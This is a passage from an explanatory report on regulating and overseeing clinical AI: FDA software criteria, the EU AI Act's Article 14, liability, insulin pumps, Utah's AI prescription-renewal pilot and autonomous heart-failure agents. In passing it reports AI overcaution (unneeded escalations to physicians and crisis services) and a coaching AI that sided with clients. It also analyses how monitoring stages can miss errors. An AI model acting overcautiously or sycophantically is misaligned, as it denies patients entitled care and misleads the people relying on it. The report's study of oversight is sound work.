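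The FDA would not enforce the device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance does not show where the line falls between these two cases. The FDA would also not enforce the rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, which helps a little, but there is no matching example for a 30-day prediction.

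The time horizon cannot be the only test, either. The FDA gives no horizon in its example of software that predicts a heart failure admission from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure, yet it treats that software as a device that supports urgent decisions. A tool that calculated Ruth's risk of readmission every morning would probably be a device too.

Software can stay outside device regulation when it uses a patient's diagnosis and other details to show a doctor the current guidelines for high blood pressure. It is less clear whether the kidney disease alert that Samal and colleagues studied can do so, because it offered ready-made orders for particular drugs. If several drugs would be reasonable, a prompt that lists them fits Criterion 3 better than one that selects a drug and dose.

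The FDA treats a single blood pressure result as medical information and a continuous recording as a pattern, and it acknowledges a continuum between them. Its examples suggest that daily home readings count as medical information, since the heart failure software with daily readings does not fail Criterion 1, whereas the ward software with hourly readings does.

The prompt would also have to let the doctor review the basis for its suggestion. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and show relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. Ruth's doctor might see the readings behind the suggestion, the guideline passage that applies, and a note that Friday's reading never arrived.

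Complex models can fail this test even when the decision is not urgent. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device because the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether the developers tested it on independent data or which variables led to the recommendation.

**Advice to patients.** An app that tells Ruth to take an extra diuretic tablet is a medical device, while software that suggests the same dose to her doctor might not be. The FDA gives the example of an app that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin. Not all devices undergo FDA review, because older policies exempt some low-risk apps from enforcement. The January guidance did not change those policies and, as Covington notes, did not clarify the status of symptom checkers and health chatbots.

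Under a separate FDA document on wellness products, also revised on 6 January, a watch can show blood pressure trends without counting as a medical device if its maker sells it only for wellness. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the watch may suggest that the wearer see a professional, but may not call the reading abnormal. Ruth could therefore get a message to see her doctor that does not tell her why.

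Generative AI has added to the uncertainty. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that ranks each software function by its activity and by the harm a wrong output could cause. The activity scale runs from information, through directing an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks as high risk even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive.

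The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle which functions are devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act approaches human review as a design requirement. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

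- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A nurse who recognises a wrong sepsis alert but cannot pause the treatment it triggered arguably lacks that authority.

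Neither article requires a person to approve each output, so Article 14 allows a human on the loop as well as a human in the loop. It also sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on the number of patients one nurse may oversee.

Medical software becomes high-risk under the EU's AI Act mainly when the Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This covers most AI software that informs treatment or monitors vital signs. Some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

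The maker of an AI monitoring device must satisfy both device law and the AI Act, but one combined assessment covers both, according to *Artificial intelligence* by Team-NB, which represents the bodies that carry out these assessments. Device law already covers safety and clinical performance. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) lists human oversight, automatic logs and training data quality among the AI Act's additions.

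Article 14 may not apply to simple tools. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, which would seem to include a monitor that sends an alert whenever heart rate passes 120. Many products that companies market as AI monitoring work this way. They would still have to comply with medical device law, but not with the AI Act's oversight duties, even though a nurse can miss or misread their alerts too.

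The duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply on 2 August 2027. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that makers need were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A model lawfully on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a monitor in 2029 that does not have to comply with Article 14. Cooley also lists an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter for public hospitals.

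Article 14 might never apply directly to medical devices. In May, legislators rejected a request from MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' association, to apply the AI requirements through device law alone. But a separate reform of device law, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would move medical devices into a part of the AI Act where the Act applies only to a limited extent, as Osborne Clarke explains. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

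Baker McKenzie expects that this would leave makers with only a few token obligations under the AI Act, but Team-NB thinks that equivalent requirements would have moved into device law. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against taking medical devices out of the Act, though its members have a commercial interest in testing them.

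Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 14 and still regulates medical software under rules from 2002, with later amendments. British and American regulators were still working on frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. UK data protection law comes closer to addressing the quality of review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and restricts significant decisions of that kind, especially when they use health data. A doctor who signed Ruth's dose changes without reading them might not count as meaningfully involved.

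### State laws on licensed judgement

In the United States, the FDA regulates products and the states license the people who practise medicine. Software that does part of a doctor's job falls under both kinds of regulation. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Some state laws protect professional titles. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from using titles such as "registered nurse". California passed one the same year that bars AI products from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. Under such laws, Ruth's app could not call itself her nurse, but it could still send the same messages under another name.

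Other laws reserve certain decisions for people. A California law in effect since 2025 requires health insurers to have a licensed professional, not AI, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Illinois bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. Neither law covers bedside monitoring. A 2026 California law that leaves professional judgement with the clinician comes closer to covering it, though the governor vetoed the companion bill on overrides. Utah has instead waived some of its rules so that AI can refill prescriptions.

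A few laws refer to human review. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have a provider read each message, but a hurried reading may be enough to qualify.

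### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice usually has to prove that the clinician's care fell below the professional standard and caused an injury. The software's recommendation is part of the evidence, but no general rule makes a clinician liable for following or rejecting it.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through the combinations. If the treatment harms Ruth, the paper's reasoning gives roughly these results for her doctor.

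| Software recommends | Doctor's response | Doctor's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Gives it | Usually protected |
| Standard dose | Gives an unusual dose instead | At risk |
| Unusual dose | Gives it | At risk |
| Unusual dose | Gives the standard dose instead | Usually protected |

The doctor is safest giving standard care whatever the software recommends, even when the unusual dose would have been better for Ruth. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could change if using a tool became part of standard care, because a doctor who ignored it might then be negligent.

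Jurors may not follow this scheme exactly. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. They saw the doctor as less liable for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly reduce the doctor's perceived liability. An override log could add to the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI, because it would give a patient's lawyer a record of each warning the doctor dismissed.

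A hospital is also usually liable for its employees' negligence, and may itself be at fault for choosing a poor tool or ignoring known defects. A patient can sue the maker over a faulty design or an inadequate warning, though American courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a product. The EU's new product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

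Criterion 4 could indirectly help American software makers in court. To stay outside device regulation, a maker has to intend that doctors use their own judgement and not rely primarily on its software. After an injury, the maker can cite that intended use and argue that the doctor made the decision.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how the person nearest an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

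This might happen in the hypothetical clinic where a nurse has 31 seconds for each alert. Suppose one alert comes with a proposal that Ruth stop her diuretic. The nurse passes it on as reviewed, unaware that a faulty scale caused it, and Ruth goes into hospital with fluid on her lungs. The clinic's managers decided how many patients to enrol, and the software's maker decided how it handles implausible weights. But the nurse's name is on the record, and she was the last person who could have stopped the error.

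The case for holding her responsible is that someone has to answer to Ruth. If everyone is responsible, the maker can blame the clinic's settings, the clinic can blame the nurse and the nurse can blame the software, leaving Ruth to work out which of them failed. A named clinician can explain the decision, and the risk to her licence gives her a reason to read carefully and refuse an impossible workload.

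That is a good argument for naming a reviewer but a weaker one for holding her solely responsible. Fear of blame can make a nurse more careful within 31 seconds, but it cannot give her time to telephone Ruth. Ruth needs one person who must answer her questions, and the law can provide that while also holding the clinic responsible for the workload and the maker for the defect. An employer or insurer often pays the damages anyway, but the nurse still faces the disciplinary hearing and the damage to her reputation.

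### Whether the rules check the quality of review

Criterion 4 concerns the software's intended use, design and labelling, so the same software meets or fails it whether a clinic gives its nurses five minutes or 31 seconds for each alert. A tool could meet the criterion even if most of its users never opened the explanation. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test whether users can review the advice.

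Article 14 would give both clinics the same override and stop functions. A regulator or court might distinguish them under Article 26 if it decided that "necessary support" includes enough time, but this is not in the text. Both clinics would satisfy a state law that requires review. In a malpractice case, a court does examine how carefully a clinician acted, but only after an injury and if the patient discovers the problem and sues.

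The FDA's discussion paper goes a little further. Innolitics reports that its proposed tests would cover automation bias and whether autonomous software waits for human approval before an irreversible step. After launch, independent clinicians might review samples of a device's real inputs and outputs. These reviews would mostly show how often the software is wrong rather than how often the clinic's own staff notice its errors.

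A regulator could measure how well clinicians catch errors by asking makers to include deliberately wrong recommendations in usability tests and report the share that clinicians caught. The test would have to match the workload in practice, since a result obtained at five minutes per alert would be weak evidence of how clinicians perform in a clinic that allows 31 seconds.

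## Tools that act without approval of each decision

When a hospital lets software act without approval of each case, a clinician decides beforehand which patients the software may treat, what it may do and within what limits. Afterwards, she deals with the cases it hands over and looks for signs that the limits are wrong.

Tools that act without approval of each decision are at level A3, bounded delegated action, on the five-level scale. Liu and Liu propose two documents to govern them. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the software may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" would link that permission to evidence from the place where staff use the software, and to the remaining risks. If the conditions were no longer met, the hospital would withhold the action, move it to a lower level or suspend it. For Ruth, the invented patient with heart failure, the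 scope might allow the software to add one diuretic tablet a day for up to three days. If her scale stopped sending weights, the software would go back to advising her nurse.

### Insulin pumps that adjust the dose

Automated insulin delivery is the established example of a tool that acts without approval of each decision. Most of its users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. The algorithm then adjusts the dose based on later readings, in a cycle engineers call a control loop.

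Control-IQ, the algorithm in pumps from the American company Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. With its standard daytime settings, it responds as follows.

| Predicted glucose (milligrams per decilitre) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the preset rate |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

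A clinician could not practically approve every adjustment an automated insulin pump makes. The sensor produces 288 glucose readings a day, and approving a response to each at ten seconds apiece would take 48 minutes per patient. Instead, the clinician and patient set the background insulin rate for each part of the day, the dose for a given amount of carbohydrate, and how far one unit should lower glucose. The algorithm uses these settings and gives only 60% of the correction dose it calculates. The patient still has to enter meals, because injected insulin acts too slowly for the pump to compensate in time for food that was not entered.

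If the insulin pump receives no sensor readings for about 20 minutes, it returns to the preset background rates. The patient can also switch off the automation, or inject insulin by hand if the pump fails.

Randomised trials support the approach. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor with an ordinary pump. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points equals about 2.6 hours a day. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. The pump's tubing had failed, and the algorithm cannot make up for a blocked tube by ordering more insulin.

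The evidence now extends to type 2 diabetes. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) studied 319 people who took insulin for the condition. After 13 weeks, the share of time that glucose was in the target range had risen from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% without it.

Insulin is well suited to automatic dosing because each adjustment is small, the sensor soon shows whether it was wrong, and the person wearing the pump can eat sugar or stop delivery. Few other treatments give such quick feedback. If software raised Ruth's dose of a heart failure drug and her potassium climbed, nobody would know until her next blood test.

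### Insulin doses by voice

People who inject long-acting insulin for type 2 diabetes need less frequent dose adjustments, usually every few days. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of software that automates these adjustments. Patients at Stanford reported their fasting glucose and insulin use to a smart speaker at home, and the software told them what dose to take, following a protocol that clinicians had set in advance.

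The trial randomly assigned 16 patients to the speaker and 16 to usual care for eight weeks. The speaker group took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while more than half of the usual-care group had not reached it by the end. Thirteen patients with the speaker had their glucose under control, compared with four in usual care.

This is a large difference for such a small trial, but the speaker also prompted patients every day. Patients with the speaker took their insulin as directed 83% of the time, compared with 50% in the other group, so the reminders may have helped as much as the automatic doses. The clinical part of the system was a fixed set of rules, and the conversational software only collected the numbers and passed on the result. Vakili later co-founded Updoc, which is now developing a heart failure agent that divides the work in a similar way.

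### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a New York health technology company, is testing an AI tool that renews prescriptions for people in Utah with chronic conditions. It covers a much wider range of drugs. State and federal laws do not ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

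The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the signed terms. Suppose Ruth lived in Utah and ran out of diuretic tablets on a Sunday. She would prove her identity online and photograph the bottle. The software would check the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It would then ask about her symptoms, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent blood tests, and compare her answers with clinical guidelines. If it found no problems, it would authorise a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the dose on the bottle didn't match the latest record, or her answers raised a concern, it would pass the case to a physician. Ruth or her pharmacist could also ask for a physician at any point.

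The AI in Utah's prescription renewal pilot may not start a new drug or change a dose. The pilot began with 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026).

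The last exclusion is incomplete. The list includes furosemide, a common diuretic for heart failure, and sacubitril with valsartan, a heart failure drug, although doctors normally check kidney function and potassium in patients who take either. The memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, another diuretic on the list, but has no such rule for furosemide.

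Physician review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after it has taken effect |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Utah requires the pilot to show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). About seven months after the January launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Physicians were still approving each renewal, although Medical Economics (2026) had described the pilot at launch as a trial of renewals without a physician's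 signature. At that point, it was an A2 tool with permission to become A3. The slow progress could reflect caution or a shortage of patients, since the state has not published how many have used it.

### What the early results show

In May, the state published a data sheet on the first five months. The AI advised renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. News reports have given both 91% and 97% as the rate at which physicians agreed with the renewals.

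The table scales these percentages to 1,000 requests, though the real sample was small.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI advised renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal on the information available | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
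| AI escalated and the physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is the fairer measure of agreement because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but not lower it. Another physician might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals. Both figures are further weakened because the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask Ruth about dizziness, they would have had no reason to object. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised the pilot for lacking an independent evaluation, and the state has since begun one.

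A request for more information does not mean the renewal would have caused harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no reviewed disagreement had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

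Even a perfect record in phase one would be weak evidence of safety. If 250 reviewed cases passed without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 serious harms in 10,000 renewals, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 250 cases in a row would pass without serious harm about 5% of the time. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so it would fall to 0.24% after 1,250 cases without serious harm. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases.

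That calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every harm, including a slow decline in kidney function. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug, so the record shows how the AI and the physician perform together. The first evidence about the AI acting alone would come from phase two.

Before the launch, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results impressed Utah's commerce department. But agreement on how to treat a new problem, such as a sore throat, is weak evidence that the AI can judge whether someone should still be taking a drug after three years.

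### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. In their letter, they argued that each refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

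The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. This answered the concern about patients in April but not the objection to phases two and three, when the same physician would review the decision too late to prevent it or would probably never see it.

The May memorandum responds more directly to the board's argument. It concedes that a patient's full record matters most in chronic illness, and that a list of dispensed drugs cannot replace one. But it argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The comparison is reasonable for a single refill but weaker for a service that might renew the same drug repeatedly, since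 an emergency refill is meant to last until the patient reaches a doctor.

The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but let them decline both. It argued that requiring either would exclude some of the people who could benefit most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the drug list and adding screening questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners. The State of Utah's undated presentation *Healthcare AI* confirms that one drug has been removed from the list.

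The pilot could change in ways the early data do not cover. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests, and his colleague Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports Mello's warning about such "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. The state says it is in no hurry to reduce the system's overcaution. If it allows a less cautious version, the 91% agreement rate will no longer describe the software patients use.

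A second Utah pilot applies the same approach to psychiatric drugs, using a system from a company called Legion. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, and that it is not allowed to renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines.

### An autonomous agent for heart failure

ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, aims to go further than renewals with a programme called ADVOCATE. The programme's goal is an agent that would care for people with heart failure around the clock. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the agents should adjust drugs, appointments, diet and exercise autonomously. This would be A3 or A4 on the scale, depending on how much the agent could adapt treatment over time.

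ARPA-H chose the teams in September 2026 and has budgeted $62.7 million over four years. Three companies are building the agent that patients will talk to:

- **Updoc** separates conversation from clinical authority. A language model talks to the patient and proposes an action, and a set of rules written by clinicians checks the proposal against approved protocols before anything happens.
- **Atman Health** is combining a clinical decision engine, based on medical evidence, with a voice interface that chooses the most useful question to ask next.
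- **Tempus AI** is extending its existing patient app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring and a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. ARPA-H's description does not mention a separate set of rules with the power to block an action.

In Updoc's design, if the language model proposed a higher dose for Ruth while her potassium was above the limit, the rules would reject it. This protects her from an invented or reckless recommendation, but not from an error in recording her symptoms. If the model misheard "I nearly fainted" and recorded no symptoms, the rules would approve a dose that was safe only for a patient who felt well. The Stevenage trial had the same weakness, because the cardiologist depended on what an administrator wrote down.

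Stanford University is building a supervisory AI to monitor these agents once they are in use. It will work in three stages, each needing more computing power than the one before. The first filters out unusual cases, the second applies rules, and the third is an auditing agent that researches a recommendation in depth. For each claim it checks, the system will give a reason that a person can inspect.

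Running the most resource-intensive check on only a few cases makes it practical to monitor everything, but the less intensive stages can miss errors. If each stage passed on only the cases it found suspicious, and each caught 90% of the unsafe cases it received, the three stages together would catch about 73%. A filter that looks for outliers would be especially likely to miss a dose that looks ordinary but is wrong for a particular patient. A supervisor built on similar language models could also make the same mistakes as the agents.

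The three companies must submit an application for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts, or by about September 2028. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems and at rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans to run them silently first, then in randomised trials, across 21 medical centres. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Those trials should show whether patients do better, which the Utah pilot has not yet measured.

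### Reviewing every case, flagged cases or a sample

When software acts by itself, a hospital has to decide which of the software's actions people will check. The most detailed account of a large system comes from mental health. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that clients of the American company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. The coach has held 352,649 conversations.

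They argue against having a clinician review every reply. People struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and the task gets harder as the software improves and errors become rarer. The company instead uses a second language model to check each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious one, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians then read a selection, starting with the safety events. They read more of the long and low-scoring conversations, and a random sample of unflagged ones.

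Human reviewers found that the safety model was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, so the team changed the model's thresholds. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in disputes with other people instead of helping the client to reflect. A clinician who read many conversations could see this pattern even if no single reply looked dangerous.

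The paper describes one company's experience, and several of its authors work there. It does not test how the three kinds of review compare. The coach is not allowed to diagnose, treat or recommend medication, so its mistakes differ from those of a prescribing tool. The invented figures below show how the choice of review could affect 10,000 automatic renewals, 50 of them unsafe.

| | Every case | Flagged cases | Random 5% sample |
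|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Unsafe cases among them | 50 | 35 | 2.5 on average |
| Share of those the reviewer recognises | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Unsafe cases found | 25 | 28 | 2 |
| Time at two minutes each | 333 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |

Here, reviewers who check only flagged cases find slightly more errors in a twentieth of the time. But this depends on the assumption that reviewers pay much closer attention when they have fewer cases. If they recognised 60% of the errors while reviewing everything, they would find 30 errors, and full review would be safer. Nobody has published these rates for prescription renewals.

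Random sampling is meant to reveal what the flags miss, and it prevents very little harm directly. In this example, 15 of the 9,500 unflagged renewals are unsafe, and a random sample of 500 unflagged renewals would have only about a 55% chance of including at least one of them. To estimate the rate of unsafe renewals that the flags miss, a hospital would have to sample for many months or sample more heavily among high-risk drugs.

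A physician who reviews a flagged renewal before it reaches the pharmacy can stop it, but one who checks a monthly sample may find the same error only after the patient has taken the tablets. Phase three of the Utah agreement would combine random samples with automatic escalation and a language model that checks every interaction. This resembles the coaching system. The safety of phase three would depend mostly on the escalation, because the samples come too late to stop a wrong renewal.

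### Support for clinicians or replacement

The argument for these tools is that they could provide care that patients currently do not get. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. Utah's office says that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, but this includes people who cannot afford the drug, and automatic renewal does not lower its price. Mello thinks the shortage of providers is a good reason to take the pilot seriously, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

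But the access argument fits some patients better than others. Doctronic can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, and patients still have to see a clinician at intervals, so it can help someone whose doctor has retired but not someone who has never had one. For a patient who already has a doctor, the main gain may be convenience. The state does not yet know which kind of patient uses the service, and says it lacks robust evidence of any benefit. ADVOCATE's agents also depend on access to clinicians, because they are supposed to pass hard cases to the clinical team. In a county without a cardiologist, that team may be far away or already overworked.

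Critics think a renewal involves more than checking a list. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argues that renewals often need individual judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board in June to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Mello adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a check-up. Ruth might come in to renew her diuretic and also get a vaccination or a referral for a new heart murmur. An automatic renewal would remove the reason for that visit.

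Accountability depends partly on contracts. Doctronic's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and not to apply the limit to renewals. Patients keep their right to sue, but Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a doctor would be. The state also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if that physician had no direct contact with the patient. This avoids blaming a person with little control, but the named prescriber may then bear little responsibility for the prescription. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania,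 has proposed licensing clinical AI to common standards, and Utah is considering a version of this with a supervised "digital residency".

The effect on jobs is harder to judge. Supporters say automatic renewals will free doctors for more complex patients, and ARPA-H says ADVOCATE will complement clinicians, not replace them. Whether that happens depends on what employers do with the time saved, as was also true of the claims about nurses' paperwork. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists what the pilot will track, including safety, adherence, workflow and cost, but not staffing. The pilot could therefore succeed on every measure without showing whether clinics employed fewer people.

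Three tests could distinguish tools that support clinicians from tools that replace them: whether a person authorises each action, who can reverse it, and whether a clinician still knows the patient. The same tools count as support under one test and replacement under another.

| Tool | Who authorises each action | Who can reverse it | Does a clinician know the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Nobody, apart from the patient at meals | The patient can stop delivery at once, but cannot remove insulin already given | Usually |
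| Doctronic, phase one | A company physician | A pharmacist before collection, or the patient by stopping the drug | Not necessarily |
| Doctronic, phase three | Nobody, in most cases | The same people, if they notice a problem | Not necessarily |
| Planned ADVOCATE agents | Nobody, for some actions | Probably the clinical team | Depends on the health system |

Authorisation is the easiest test to apply, and it determines where a tool falls on the five-level scale. But few patients would agree with classing a Doctronic physician who has never met Ruth as support, and an insulin pump that her own diabetes team set up as replacement.

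Reversibility is a better guide to risk, but being able to reverse an action helps only if someone finds out in time that it was wrong. A person wearing an insulin pump has a sensor and an alarm, while a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing on a renewed drug may feel nothing. Letting a tool act without approval is therefore easier to defend when harm shows early, and drugs whose harm appears only in blood tests should be renewed only after those tests.

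The critics seem to fear most that patients will lose a clinician who knows them. Much ordinary care has the same problem, as Utah's memorandum implies, because a covering doctor or a telehealth company may also renew a prescription for a stranger. That loss is therefore a poor reason to ban only AI, but asking whether a clinician still knows the patient is a good way to tell what the AI has replaced. In Utah, the required visits are a practical way to check. If patients keep attending them, the software has mostly replaced the paperwork between visits. If the state later allows longer gaps between visits because the renewals seem to be going well, the software will be replacing appointments at which a clinician would have examined the patient.
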